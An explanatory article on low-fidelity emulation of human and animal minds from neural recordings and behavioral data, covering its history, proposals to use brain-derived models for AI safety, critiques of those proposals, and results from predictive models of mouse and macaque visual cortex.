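# Low-fidelity emulation of human minds from neural recordings and individual behavioral data

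## What low-fidelity emulation is

Low-fidelity emulation trains a computer model on recordings of neural activity, or on records of behavior and language, to reproduce what a brain or a person does without copying the brain's wiring. Its advocates, who usually write "lo-fi", contrast it with whole brain emulation, an older plan to simulate a brain from a detailed map of its cells and connections. Much of the interest comes from people who worry about advanced AI and want human-like software sooner than brain mapping could provide it.

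Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out the standard version of the older plan in *Whole Brain Emulation*. Engineers would scan one particular brain in fine detail and build a software model faithful enough to behave essentially as the original does. They would need a complete database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but they would not have to understand why any piece of cortex is organized as it is.

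That database is the obstacle. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), complete wiring diagrams down to the synapse (the junction between two neurons) existed in 2025 only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped at that resolution was about one cubic millimeter of cortex, and proofreaders had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. A whole human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and images of it at ten-nanometer resolution would take up at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

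Low-fidelity emulation is built without a map of the brain. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024), the report of a two-day meeting in Berkeley, uses "lo-fi" for whole-brain models built from partial data and records proponents' view that this route would be faster and cheaper. The distinction from map-based emulation is not perfectly sharp, since some lo-fi plans include a brain scan late in the project as a check. But *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same distinction, listing "embodied digital twins", which are trained on brain activity and behavior, separately from biophysically detailed models.

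### Simulation and emulation

Taken strictly, the name is a misnomer. For Sandberg and Bostrom, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics behind them, at some suitable level of description. They also put the difference in symbols. A system has a state x(t), which changes by a rule f given an input I, and a second rule g turns the state into an output O:

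x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own state X and rules F and G simulates the system if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, for the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the system only if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabeling of the states. A model of a brain would probably fail even the simulation test if it were applied strictly. Even a circuit of three neurons can be chaotic, so a tiny difference in the starting state grows until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard for brains, that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise.

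A low-fidelity model is built to reproduce the outputs. Neural recordings, where they exist, also provide a sample of x(t), which narrows the choice of F but doesn't determine it. Although it is still called emulation, low-fidelity emulation is a kind of simulation in this vocabulary, and Zanichelli and colleagues accordingly classify a language model trained on someone's diary as a simulation of the diarist.

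### What the models learn from

Methods for recording neurons differ greatly in how many cells they cover and how precisely they time each cell's activity. Electrodes inserted into the brain detect the electrical pulses, or spikes, of nearby neurons to the millisecond, but they typically reach only hundreds to a few thousand cells. In calcium imaging, researchers give neurons a fluorescent indicator that brightens when calcium flows into a firing cell, then film the tissue through a microscope. They have recorded about a million neurons of mouse cortex at once with this method, though usually too slowly to detect single spikes. Calcium imaging depends on genetic tools that researchers can't currently use in people, so single-neuron data from humans comes from clinical patients with electrodes in their brains. In one study that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers recorded a total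 of 596 neurons from eight neurosurgery patients, in recordings of 10 to 20 minutes.

Most other human brain data is much coarser. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in blocks of tissue a few millimeters across, and these changes lag neural activity by several seconds. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the summed voltage of very large groups of neurons. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors around the head to measure the magnetic fields from the neurons' electrical currents, and usually locates the source of the activity somewhat better than EEG. EEG and MEG follow activity millisecond by millisecond, but none of the three methods can resolve a single neuron. Modelers who want a lot of human data still use all three because they are safe to use on healthy volunteers for hours.

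Behavioral data pooled from many people costs far less to collect than neural recordings. It includes choices in psychology experiments, eye movements, photo captions and text from the web, and a model fitted to it learns what people tend to do. There is much less data from any one person, perhaps a diary, some interviews and the answers to a few questionnaires. LLM twins are large language models that are given this individual data and meant to respond as that person would.

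Whatever the data, the training methods are mostly borrowed from ordinary machine learning. In imitation learning, a model receives a situation as input and adjusts its weights until it produces the action that a demonstrator took in that situation. This requires no reward signal or trial and error. Distillation also works by imitation, but a "student" network learns to reproduce the full output of a "teacher" network. If the teacher gives a picture a 70 percent chance of being a cat and a 20 percent chance of being a fox, the student learns both numbers, and so learns something about which animals look alike that the label "cat" alone would not teach it. Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from a large dataset and trains it further on a smaller, more specific one, in the hope that it keeps most of its general ability.

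### Where the idea came from

Gwern Branwen's *WBE and DRL* (2018) brought these pieces together. The title refers to whole brain emulation and deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial, error and reward. The essay describes a "middle way", in which recordings of human brains and bodies guide the training of an otherwise standard network. It credits the idea to a Reddit commentator, starspawn0, who had posted about it a year earlier. Gwern objected that most discussions assumed a choice between learning intelligence from scratch and scanning a brain neuron by neuron.

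In the simplest case, eye tracking, a network learns to predict where a driver looks, so it does not have to learn from scratch which parts of a road scene matter. A more ambitious method starts by recording many people's brains while they view a set of images. A "seed" network is then adjusted so that its internal activations come closer to one person's recordings, and the process is repeated with the next person. If this works, the network ends up near what all the brains have in common and should need less data to learn a new task. Gwern also suggested using brain activity directly as the reward signal for things people find hard to label or explain, such as moral judgments or feelings of safety and fairness.

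Gwern conceded that these methods did not beat conventional ones on any task, but found it remarkable that they worked at all. Some may not have worked. One EEG result on the essay's list was a classifier that seemed to recognize what kind of object a person was looking at. Li and colleagues showed in 2018 that this result depended on the order of the pictures. The experimenters had shown all the pictures of one kind together, so the classifier could tell the kinds apart by slow drifts in the signal. It failed when the kinds were randomly mixed. Gwern acknowledged the problem but still thought the idea was sound.

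The essay's long-range guess was that a network imitating human brains could reach general intelligence well before anyone emulated a brain. Large language models have since made that guess look partly right, though they imitate human text rather than brain activity. A forum post, *Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems* ("ems" are emulated people), describes language models as imitation learning from humans and takes their human-like output as a sign that neural networks can support human-like thought even with a design very unlike the brain's. It proposes training a roughly brain-shaped network on data from brain implants.

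The name "lo-fi" was in use by May 2023, when the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports speculative technology, gathered some thirty researchers near Oxford. One working group planned a project called Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) lists Gwern, the AI researcher Jacob Cannell, the philosopher Robert Long and a prospective funder among those interested. The group wanted to film and record a mouse for its entire life, then build a virtual mouse in a simulated copy of its surroundings. A neural network would control the virtual body. The whole simulation would be differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a small change in any of the network's weights would change the mismatch between the virtual mouse and the real one. Training would repeatedly adjust the weights to shrink that mismatch. Afterward, the group would scan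 the mouse's connectome, its wiring diagram, to check that the network was functionally equivalent to it. The group estimated the cost at around $10 million (Foresight Institute, 2023). The project came sixth of eight in the participants' vote. A year later, at the Berkeley meeting, lo-fi emulation was one of the four main routes under discussion.

Catalin Mitelut, a neuroscientist at New York University and the University of Basel, has the most developed experimental version. Mitelut calls the models HMBMs, for behavior models built from high-precision, multimodal datasets, and has been recording rodents that behave naturally for weeks at a time. The plan that Rao summarizes would add electrodes to record the animals' neurons along with their behavior as they roam an open space, then train the kind of network used for language to predict what the animals and their neurons will do next. Mitelut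 proposes judging success with a Turing test for agency. A machine passes Turing's original test if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's, and in Mitelut's version the model would have to match an animal's natural behavior.

### The argument and its main assumption

All of these plans rest on the same claim about information. Everything a system does results from how it is built, so a large and varied enough record of its inputs and outputs indirectly encodes its structure, and a network trained on that record should recover some of that structure. On this view, a good deal of distillation from humans has already happened. When engineers train a network on millions of photographs captioned by people, the network absorbs part of the captioners' visual system, and nobody has to know the distribution of receptor proteins in visual cortex. The mouse group concluded that if functional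 equivalence is all that anyone needs, researchers should aim for it directly and skip the neuroscience.

The weak point of low-fidelity emulation is how much of the underlying structure it captures. Imagine a device that has only ever added pairs of numbers below 100. It might contain an adding circuit or a table of 10,000 stored answers, and no record of its past sums can show which, though a sum outside that range would. Lo-fi advocates suggest collecting more varied data. They also suggest constraining the network's design before training, since a network too small to hold the table has to learn something closer to the rule.

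Zanichelli and colleagues describe a fruit fly model by Cowley and colleagues that partly recovered neural activity after learning only from behavior. Cowley and colleagues recorded 459 pairs of flies in courtship and silenced one of 23 types of visual neuron at a time in the males. Their network had one internal unit for each type, and they switched off the matching unit whenever they trained on a fly with that type silenced. The units showed a 35 percent correlation with the activity of real neurons in separate recordings. This recovery required deliberate interference with the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues think the same holds generally, because passive recordings often fail to determine a single set of model parameters, however many hours are recorded.

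Low-fidelity emulation can tolerate the wrong internal structure as long as the behavior is right, but it depends on the assumption that a good fit to the recorded data carries over to situations the data doesn't cover, which machine learning researchers call out of distribution. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that this assumption holds for the diary model. A diary contains far less information than is needed to specify the brain of the person who wrote it, so the model can have the author's style and opinions and still go wrong on anything new. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. Proponents also recognize the difficulty. The table of risks that Rao reproduces from the Berkeley meeting lists lack of data and the difficulty of spanning all the relevant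 tasks and behaviors first among the entries for lo-fi emulation. The mouse group planned to test the assumption directly by giving a two-year-old mouse and its model tasks that were new to both.

### People in general and one person

Writers on the subject often conflate the aim of building a model that thinks and acts as people generally do with that of building a model of a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish the corresponding goals in whole brain emulation. A "mind emulation" is detailed and correct enough to produce the effects of a mind, and a "person emulation" does so for one particular mind. The mouse project was about one mouse, while Gwern's essay is about people in general. It treats each brain as one sample from a distribution and looks for the generic algorithm that all of them run in slightly different ways.

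The difference matters most in evaluation. If 80 percent of people answer yes to a question, a model that always predicts yes will have 80 percent accuracy without having learned anything about any individual. That may be good enough for imitating people in general, but it fails at imitating one person. The high accuracy hides this failure, and only a test of whether the model correctly predicts differences between people will reveal it.

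The aims can still share most of the work. In a later proposal, *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* (AUNN is a network design), Gwern suggests training one large model on every kind of brain data from as many subjects as possible, then specializing it to an individual with as much scanning as the budget allows. The better the general model, the less scanning each person would need. He assumes that human brains are overwhelmingly alike, and that the differences between people come down to a few million letters of DNA, a few megabytes of personal history and a limited set of brain regions that could be scanned first. Gwern admits to "furiously handwaving" about how to train such a model on whole-brain signals. LLM twins follow the same two steps with text instead of scans. They start with a language model trained on the writing of millions of people, then add whatever one person has left on record.

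## The safety proposals made since 2024

The most thorough case for using models of the brain to make AI safer is the roadmap by Mineault and colleagues, published in November 2024 and revised in April 2025. Its three lead authors worked with the Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropy that funds research on aging and the brain. The roadmap collects ideas that had mostly existed as white papers, blog posts and short talks. It assesses how much each might improve safety and whether it is feasible, and favors ideas that would not make AI much more capable.

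### The seven proposals

The roadmap sorts its proposals by robustness, specification and assurance, a scheme that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2018. A robust system copes with inputs unlike its training data, or at least fails gracefully. Such inputs include adversarial ones, which someone has altered slightly to fool the system. Specification means giving a system goals that match its designers' intentions, so that it doesn't find a way to score well without doing the task. Assurance means being able to check that a system works as intended, for instance by examining its internal workings. Mineault and colleagues use the label "simulation" for proposals that aim at all three properties by reproducing a human mind.

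| Proposal | Safety property | Low-fidelity emulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Build sensory twins, find out what makes them robust and use it in AI | Robustness | Yes, of part of a brain |
| Build embodied twins | Simulation | Yes |
| Build biophysically detailed models from wiring diagrams and recordings | Simulation | No (whole brain emulation) |
| Scale up existing probabilistic models of human thinking | Simulation, assurance | Only where people's behavior trains the model |
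| Train AI systems further on brain data (brain-tuning) | Specification, robustness | Partly |
| Infer the brain's loss and reward functions, the quantities that its learning minimizes or maximizes | Specification | No |
| Use neuroscience methods to look inside AI systems | Assurance | No |

Brain-tuning is a borderline case because it uses the same kind of data as a twin but produces a language or vision model that still does its original job, with internal states somewhat closer to a brain's. Only the embodied twin is meant to stand in for a whole person or animal, and its safety argument is the most ambitious.

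### Why an embodied twin might be safer

Interest in low-fidelity emulation grew partly out of a workshop in January 2023. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* (Thiergart and Norman, 2023) reports that 16 researchers spent two hours comparing six ways neurotechnology might help align AI with human values. The approaches they ranked highest for impact were also the ones they thought least feasible and slowest to develop. Mineault and colleagues cite the workshop as finding that emulation was potentially the most impactful approach but the least technically feasible, and they present embodied twins as a response to that problem.

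The ranking is weak evidence. Each breakout group ranked the approaches on a single variable, and the group that ranked impact had to assume every approach would succeed. Nobody joined the group on cost, so the organizers quickly ranked that themselves. The ranking also assessed whole brain emulation, which would reproduce all of human cognition. A model trained on partial recordings might be much more feasible but lose most of the impact.

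In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave three reasons why whole brain emulation might be safe: people could understand minds derived from their own, such minds might inherit human values, and the huge investment in scanning would give the world time to prepare. Mineault and colleagues find flaws in all three. People may not be able to reason about a mind that runs much faster than theirs, human motives include aggression and the pursuit of power, and crude simulations might help people build better ones sooner than expected. They argue, however, that a simulation only has to be safer than the other routes to general AI. Bostrom's third reason largely doesn't apply to low-fidelity emulation, since its main attraction is that it should be quicker and cheaper.

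For embodied twins, the roadmap adds an argument about narrowing the set of possible systems:

1. Many different systems could behave intelligently and adapt to new circumstances, but only a small proportion of them would behave safely around people.
2. A system that also has to match recorded brain activity and control a body has fewer possible designs than one that only has to behave intelligently.
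3. The designs that remain include a larger proportion of safe ones.

Mineault and colleagues say that these constraints "may" shrink the set toward safe behavior, and that whether this premise is correct "will need careful examination". The third step is the one that matters most for safety, and it doesn't follow from the second. If S means that a capable system is safe, and C means that it meets the constraints, Bayes' rule gives

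P(S | C) = P(S) × P(C | S) / P(C)

The proportion of safe systems rises only if safe systems are more likely than capable systems in general to meet the constraints. Suppose there are 1,000 capable systems, 10 of them safe, and the constraints rule out 900. If eight of the remaining 100 are safe, the proportion rises from 1 percent to 8 percent. If only one is safe, the proportion is still 1 percent.

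There is some reason to expect an improvement, since human brains meet the constraints and most people live among others without seriously harming them. But the brains of cruel people meet the constraints too. Even if the argument is entirely correct, the resulting system would be about as safe as a person in the same position, who might also be copied many times and run at high speed.

The existing evidence concerns robustness more than motives. Mineault and colleagues cite studies in which models generalized better when they were trained on more varied data or made consistent with a wiring diagram. They suggest that recordings made while researchers stimulate neurons could also help a model learn what causes what, but they note that nobody has a precise mathematical theory of when such simulations remain stable. Each addition might narrow the set further, but wiring diagrams in particular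 would bring back some of the expense that low-fidelity emulation was supposed to avoid.

Recordings will never cover every situation, so the roadmap suggests giving the twin more training in virtual environments, possibly by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning would reward the twin for succeeding at tasks. Unless the designers also penalize it for drifting from the brain data, it could gradually leave the narrowed set that was supposed to make it safe.

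### Copying some human traits and leaving others

Mineault and colleagues ask "Are humans safe?" and answer, roughly, that humans are not safe enough to copy whole. People wage war, favor their own families and political groups, and rely on mental shortcuts that others can exploit. Choosing an admirable person such as Gandhi as the template would raise hard questions about identity and values. It also might not work, because a copy can behave unexpectedly if it gets some physical detail wrong or has different experiences, just as identical twins can lead very different lives.

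An alternative proposal is selective replication, in which researchers would identify traits that are good for safety, work out how the brain produces them and build them into AI. The main examples are robust perception, cooperation and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. Its proponents think this is easier for someone who understands what problem the brain is solving, or what procedure it uses, than for someone who copies the neurons that carry out the procedure.

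Training on raw recordings seems unlikely to be selective in this way. A network that learns to predict brain activity is penalized for every error, whether the activity underlies kindness or resentment. Modelers can choose what to record, and for perception that may be enough. They can show an animal images, record from its visual cortex and test whether the model is harder to fool. Cooperation is harder to isolate, because people use much the same understanding of others to comfort them and to deceive them. Rao's account of the Foresight Institute's 2024 workshop lists among the risks an AI with cognitive empathy but no affective empathy, which would understand people's feelings without sharing them.

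One idea from the 2023 workshop could make the selection more explicit by labeling a large collection of brain recordings with the traits and values that went with each brain state, so that a model could learn to distinguish those traits and values. But someone would have to decide which recordings showed fairness, for example, and the model would learn that person's judgment along with whatever was in the brain data.

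The other option is to train on everything and remove the bad parts afterward. Mineault and colleagues hope that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a trained network, will eventually allow this, though they call its use on detailed brain models speculative. They review mixed results from language models. Researchers can "steer" a model by pushing its internal activity in a chosen direction, and one demonstration made a version of the chatbot Claude keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. However, most units in a language model respond to several unrelated concepts, and estimates of the share with a single clear meaning range from zero to 35 percent. Switching off the units involved in an unwanted behavior may not remove it, because other parts of the network can do the same job. An embodied twin would use similar networks and probably have the same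 problems.

Selective replication also conflicts with the narrowing argument, because it leaves out some of the brain. According to that argument, every extra constraint helps, so it is best to match as much of the brain as possible. The roadmap's answer to the question about human safety therefore suits sensory twins and brain-tuning much better than embodied twins.

### The Foresight Institute's workshop and grants

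The Foresight Institute's workshop in May 2024 brought together more than sixty researchers, entrepreneurs and funders to compare routes from neuroscience to safe AI. They saw advantages in low-fidelity emulation because it might be ready before advanced AI arrives, would run on the same kinds of network as current AI, and would be easy for engineers to modify. They also thought it could help correct a map-based emulation whose activity or behavior had strayed from the original's. The drawbacks they listed included the abuse of large datasets on behavior and brain activity, and greater uncertainty in testing whether a model might be conscious and able to suffer.

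The participants estimated that a low-fidelity human emulation would take seven years and cost $1 billion to $2 billion, compared with about ten years and $2 billion to $4 billion for a map-based one. For a mouse, they estimated four years and at least $20 million for the low-fidelity version. Rao calls these figures ballpark estimates and notes that the participants did not all agree. The working group on low-fidelity emulation, for example, expected comprehensive human modeling to take up to 20 years. The group on map-based emulation considered its own route safer but thought combining the two could be beneficial.

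Foresight had been funding work of this kind since 2023. It gave Catalin Mitelut a grant to build artificial agents from data on rodent behavior. The project also examines how to model the animals' rewards and values, and whether adversarial inputs can make the behavior models fail. At the workshop, Foresight announced a $1 million prize for a low-fidelity emulation of a mouse brain and proposed a $20 million program of grants and prizes for brain emulation in general.

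The Foresight Institute's later call for proposals asked for emulations that simulate human-like cognition "without full structural fidelity". Its *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* lists possible projects, such as predictive models of laboratory animals, cheaper ways of collecting data and better predictions of behavior in unfamiliar situations. Individual grants usually run from $10,000 to a little over $300,000, and Foresight gives $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year in total. A full year's grants would cover about a quarter of the $20 million that the workshop participants had estimated a low-fidelity mouse emulation would cost.

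The grantees named on the program's page are Mitelut, now listed with Netholabs, Isaak Freeman of Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT, Maximilian Schons of Eon Systems, PK Douglas of Neurotrust AI and Uwe Kortshagen of the University of Minnesota. Much of the money has gone to work that is not low-fidelity emulation in the strict sense. The page describes five past projects as examples:

- a simulation of a brain growing from a single cell
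- a model of cognition based on small, repeated brain circuits
- a related type of neural network
- a method for mapping brain wiring with light microscopes
- an online map of debates about neurotechnology

None of these descriptions mentions training a model to match recordings. Foresight has said it is changing the program's focus and will fund only a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round.

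Some of the people behind these proposals have since put more emphasis on map-based emulation. Schons and Niccolò Zanichelli, one of the roadmap's lead authors, led the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. The report recommends starting with small animals and combining their complete wiring diagrams with whole-brain recordings, including some made while researchers deliberately disturb the brain's activity. Models trained on those animals would learn to infer a neuron's behavior from its structure, which would help with larger brains that nobody can record completely. Davy Deng, a doctoral student in Boyden's laboratory at MIT's McGovern Institute, is taking a similar approach. According to the institute, he is trying to build a digital brain from several kinds of high-resolution data on small animals, and he considers a small worm the most promising place to start.

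Schons also wrote an essay to accompany the 2025 report, *Building Brains on a Computer*, published by Asimov Press. He admits that the speed of AI development has made him less certain of one assumption behind his interest in brain emulation. He now sees other uses that may be even more valuable, such as studying nature's solutions to computational problems and running some mental health experiments on a computer first. He optimistically estimates that a first human emulation could cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive in the late 2040s, far beyond what the workshop participants had guessed a year earlier.

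### Partial emulations and AI capabilities

Some people who work on AI risk think that emulation research could do harm long before it does any good. They accept that a complete human emulation might be safe, or at least safer than other advanced AI, but they expect most projects to stop at a partial one. A project would first need accurate models of single neurons, patches of cortex or a brain's behavior over half a minute. Any of these might reveal something about how brains learn and solve problems, and AI companies are well placed to exploit such a discovery before a complete emulation exists.

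The parts of the brain that are emulated first may also be the wrong ones for safety. The cortex, which handles much of perception and reasoning, has a fairly uniform structure, and researchers can test a model of it by giving it problems to solve. Drives such as anger and attachment depend heavily on many small, distinct groups of cells deeper in the brain, and it is much harder to check whether a model gets angry at the right times. A successful model of the cortex alone could have much of human ability but very little of what makes people care about each other.

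This objection applies especially to low-fidelity emulation, which relies on machine learning to fill in whatever the recordings leave out. Engineers can easily measure whether a change makes a model more useful, but it is much harder to measure whether it makes the model more human. Training is therefore likely to fill the gaps with abilities that didn't come from a person. The more of the model it fills in this way, the weaker the claim that the model is safe because it is derived from a human mind.

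Thiergart and Norman raise the worry more generally, suggesting that a technology that adds more to AI's capabilities than to its alignment perhaps shouldn't count as an alignment approach. Secrecy might reduce the risk, but they doubt that every project could maintain it, because investors may want access to the technology and competitors may develop it anyway. Foresight's program instead favors open infrastructure, partly to prevent a few organizations from controlling the technology, and the workshop's low-fidelity group also called for open data.

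So far, AI developers have taken little from detailed brain research. This is consistent with the critics' view that neuroscientists have not yet come close enough to emulating anything important. Their objection is hard to test in advance because they expect the harm to begin only when the research starts to succeed.

Mineault and colleagues offer a partial reply. They argue that even if embodied twins have only a narrow path to making AI safer, large datasets and virtual animals would speed up neuroscience and help medicine. Researchers could run experiments quickly on a virtual animal and use the results to decide what to test in a real one. These are good reasons to collect the data, but they don't settle the dispute over AI risk, because the same data would also help developers build more capable AI.

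A stronger reply is that the risk depends on what a particular project would reveal. Language models are already very good at applying what people know, so a twin that only reproduces a person's existing knowledge and habits would give AI developers little that they don't have. Learning how brains figure out new things would be more dangerous. Research on the circuits behind social drives might teach alignment researchers a good deal about human motives while revealing much less about how brains learn. However, this defense covers only modest versions of low-fidelity emulation. A twin that cannot learn anything new is fairly harmless to publish, but it could not replace the advanced AI that proponents of emulation are worried about.

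## Predicting how neurons respond to what an animal sees

The sensory twin is the most modest and the furthest along of the roadmap's proposals for copying some or all of a brain from recordings. It takes in what an animal sees and predicts how strongly each recorded neuron will respond. Most of the work has been on mice and macaque monkeys, particularly on the regions V1 and V4. V1, the primary visual cortex, is where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. V4 is a later visual region in the macaque, where neurons respond to more complex shapes and textures.

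### Core and readout

A sensory twin has a shared core and a separate readout for each neuron. The core takes in an image or video clip and extracts features, such as edges at various angles. It is usually a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture. Each neuron's readout is a list of weights that combines these features into a prediction of that neuron's response. Many readouts also include a position in the image, because a visual neuron responds to only a small part of the scene.

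An hour of recording from one neuron is far too little to learn a good set of visual features. But neurons in the same region respond to many of the same features, so modelers train one shared core on thousands of neurons, often from several animals. Only the readouts are specific to each neuron. Some twins also take in the animal's eye position, pupil size and running speed, all of which affect the responses.

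Training adjusts the core and the readouts together to reduce the mismatch between the predicted response r and the recorded response y. There are two common ways to measure it:

squared error = (y − r)²

Poisson loss = r − y log r

The Poisson loss comes from a standard model of spike counts in which the variance equals the mean. Under that model, three extra spikes are surprising from a neuron expected to fire once but unremarkable from one expected to fire fifty times, whereas squared error penalizes both misses equally. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, compared the two losses on recordings from mouse visual cortex and found a 9.6 percent difference in predictive accuracy in favor of the Poisson loss.

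### How good a prediction can be

A neuron doesn't respond in exactly the same way when an animal sees the same picture twice, so even a perfect model of its response to pictures would make errors. Researchers estimate this variation by repeating some of the pictures, then leave it out of the score. The result is the fraction of explainable variance explained, or FEVE:

FEVE = 1 − (mean squared error − noise variance) / (total variance − noise variance)

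Suppose a neuron's responses have a total variance of 10, of which 6 is noise, as estimated by repeating the same pictures. A model with a mean squared error of 7 explains only 30 percent of the total variance. But only 4 of the 10 is explainable, and the model explains 3 of that 4, so its FEVE is 0.75.

Many studies instead report the correlation between predicted and recorded responses. The square of a noise-corrected, or normalized, correlation is roughly the FEVE, so a normalized correlation of 0.65 corresponds to a FEVE of about 0.42.

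### How accuracy grows with recording time

The neuroscientists Olshausen and Field once estimated that their field still did not know what 85 percent of V1 was doing. To find out how much data a good model would need, Mineault and colleagues gathered results from ten studies, converted them to FEVE and plotted them against recording time. They found that an S-shaped curve fitted the results in mouse V1, macaque V1 and macaque V4:

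FEVE = σ(a log t + c),  where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the recording time, a sets how steeply accuracy rises, and c shifts the curve left or right. In 2024 they extended the curves and projected that reaching an average FEVE of 80 percent would take 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4. A single session with modern electrodes lasts 3 or 4 hours at most, so V4 would require recording over several days.

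These projections are for favorable conditions, because nearly all the studies used still natural images, and the test images resembled the training images. The studies also prepared their data in different ways. Where a study gave only a correlation, Mineault and colleagues squared it, which underestimates the FEVE if the correlation was not already corrected for noise.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this shape. If the core is already correct and only a linear readout with M weights remains to be learned, then after N recorded responses with noise variance v (in units where the explainable variance is 1),

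FEVE ≈ N / (N + Mv) = σ(log N − log M − log v)

With 100 weights and a noise variance of 4, the readout would reach 50 percent after 400 responses and 80 percent after 1,600. Mineault and colleagues derived this relationship for an idealized linear neuron but found a curve of the same shape in simulations of more realistic neurons.

### When the core is wrong

Better readouts can't make up for a core that computes the wrong features. Some V1 neurons respond to an edge only at an exact position, others respond even if it shifts a little, and many are somewhere in between. A model that just adds up the brightness of pixels can capture the position-sensitive part of an in-between neuron's response but never the tolerant part. Mineault and colleagues simulated neurons of this kind and found that the whole curve shrinks:

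FEVE = R² × σ(a log t + b log R² + c)

R² is the core's ceiling, the FEVE that its features would allow after unlimited recording. If it is 0.7, no amount of recording from a neuron will bring that neuron's FEVE above 70 percent. The term with b is there because the part of the response that the core can't capture also acts like extra noise, which makes the readout take longer to learn.

Modelers can raise the ceiling by training the core on more data, including data from other neurons and animals. Mineault and colleagues assumed that this follows a similar curve:

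R² = σ(a_core log(t × number of neurons) + c_core)

They fitted the combined law to results that Lurz and colleagues had published on mouse V1 in 2021, and found a slope of 1.13 for the readout but only 0.15 for the core. To see what these slopes imply, consider raising each term from 50 to 80 percent. The input to σ must increase from 0 to log 4, or about 1.39. The derivation for the linear neuron works only with natural logarithms, and if the fitted slopes use them too, the amount of data must grow by a factor of

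e^(1.39/1.13) ≈ 3.4 for the readout,

e^(1.39/0.15) ≈ 10,000 for the core.

The second number is more attainable than it looks, because it is recording time multiplied by neurons, and modelers can pool neurons from many animals. It is also very uncertain. If the core's slope were 0.30 instead of 0.15, the factor would be about 100. The estimate also comes from five parameters fitted to a single study. Still, the difference between the two slopes is large enough to affect the earlier projections. The simple law sets no limit below 100 percent, so the estimates of 3, 8 and 26 hours assume that the core will be good enough by then.

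### The mouse visual cortex foundation model

Wang and colleagues ran the most thorough test so far of the idea of a shared core. They used calcium imaging to record about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice, which watched film with their heads fixed in place but could run on a treadmill. Their network has two modules in addition to the core and readout. One uses eye tracking to calculate what part of the screen the mouse was looking at and from what angle. The other uses running speed and pupil size to estimate how active and attentive the mouse was. The core is partly recurrent, so earlier frames can affect its response to the current one.

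They trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice, covering about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas. Then they froze the core and fitted only the remaining modules to new mice, using between 4 and 76 minutes of film for each. For comparison, they trained complete models from scratch on each new mouse alone.

On new natural film, the models with the shared core needed less than 30 minutes of data to pass a median normalized correlation of 0.65 in every mouse, while the models trained from scratch needed more than 60. The saving was greater for drifting Gabor patterns, which are moving stripes that fade out at the edges. For these, the models with the shared core needed 16 minutes to exceed 0.55, and the others needed over an hour. Mineault and colleagues give the saving as 16 minutes against 76, apparently from this comparison. For natural film, a safer estimate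 is that the shared core roughly halved the recording time.

The Gabor result also bears on the main assumption of low-fidelity emulation, that a model that fits well will also predict well in new situations. Wang and colleagues trained every part of the model on natural film, then tested it on still photographs and four kinds of artificial stimulus: the Gabor patterns, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of drifting dots. The shared core improved predictions for all of them. They also compared the edge angle each real neuron preferred with the angle its simulated counterpart preferred. The median difference was 4 degrees for the most selective 11 percent of neurons and 7 degrees for a broader group of 43 percent.

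The model does generalize, but over a limited range. The artificial stimuli look unlike film, but a network that has learned to detect edges and motion in film already has most of what it needs to process them. The mice were also in the same situation throughout, watching a screen with nothing to do. The tests did not measure how well the model would predict the same neurons in a mouse that was hunting or frightened.

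The absolute accuracy also leaves room for improvement. For one mouse from the MICrONS project, the researchers had only 33 to 53 minutes of training data per session. With the shared core, the median normalized correlation in these sessions rose from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76. The upper end corresponds to a FEVE of about 58 percent. The roadmap projected 80 percent in mouse V1 but assumed eight hours of data, so this result neither confirms nor contradicts the projection.

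Scientists also used the MICrONS mouse to test whether a model trained only on activity learns anything about structure. After the recordings, they sliced a cubic millimeter of the mouse's cortex and mapped its cells and connections. Wang and colleagues used each neuron's 512 readout weights to predict which of four visual areas it was in, and were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They also predicted which of 11 anatomical types a cell belonged to with 32 percent accuracy, compared with 9 percent for guessing. In related work, the weights helped predict which neurons had synapses with each other, even after accounting for how close their branches were.

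These results support the claim that a record of activity contains information about the circuitry behind it, but the model doesn't reproduce that circuitry. The researchers needed the anatomical map to train their classifiers, and 32 percent is far too low to identify a neuron's type reliably.

### Larger models since 2025

The largest successor is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) combined 323 recording sessions from 73 mice for this model, including the data that Wang and colleagues had used. The paper reports over 2.3 million neurons, while the *OmniMouse* project page (Willeke, Turishcheva and Gilbert) lists 3.1 million. Both figures count some cells more than once, since researchers often scanned the same tissue repeatedly.

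During training, Willeke and colleagues hide part of the data, usually one second of activity from up to 3,072 neurons. The network fills it in using the film, the mouse's behavior, the neurons' earlier activity, the current activity of other neurons or some combination of these. It can also predict running speed, gaze and pupil size from neural activity.

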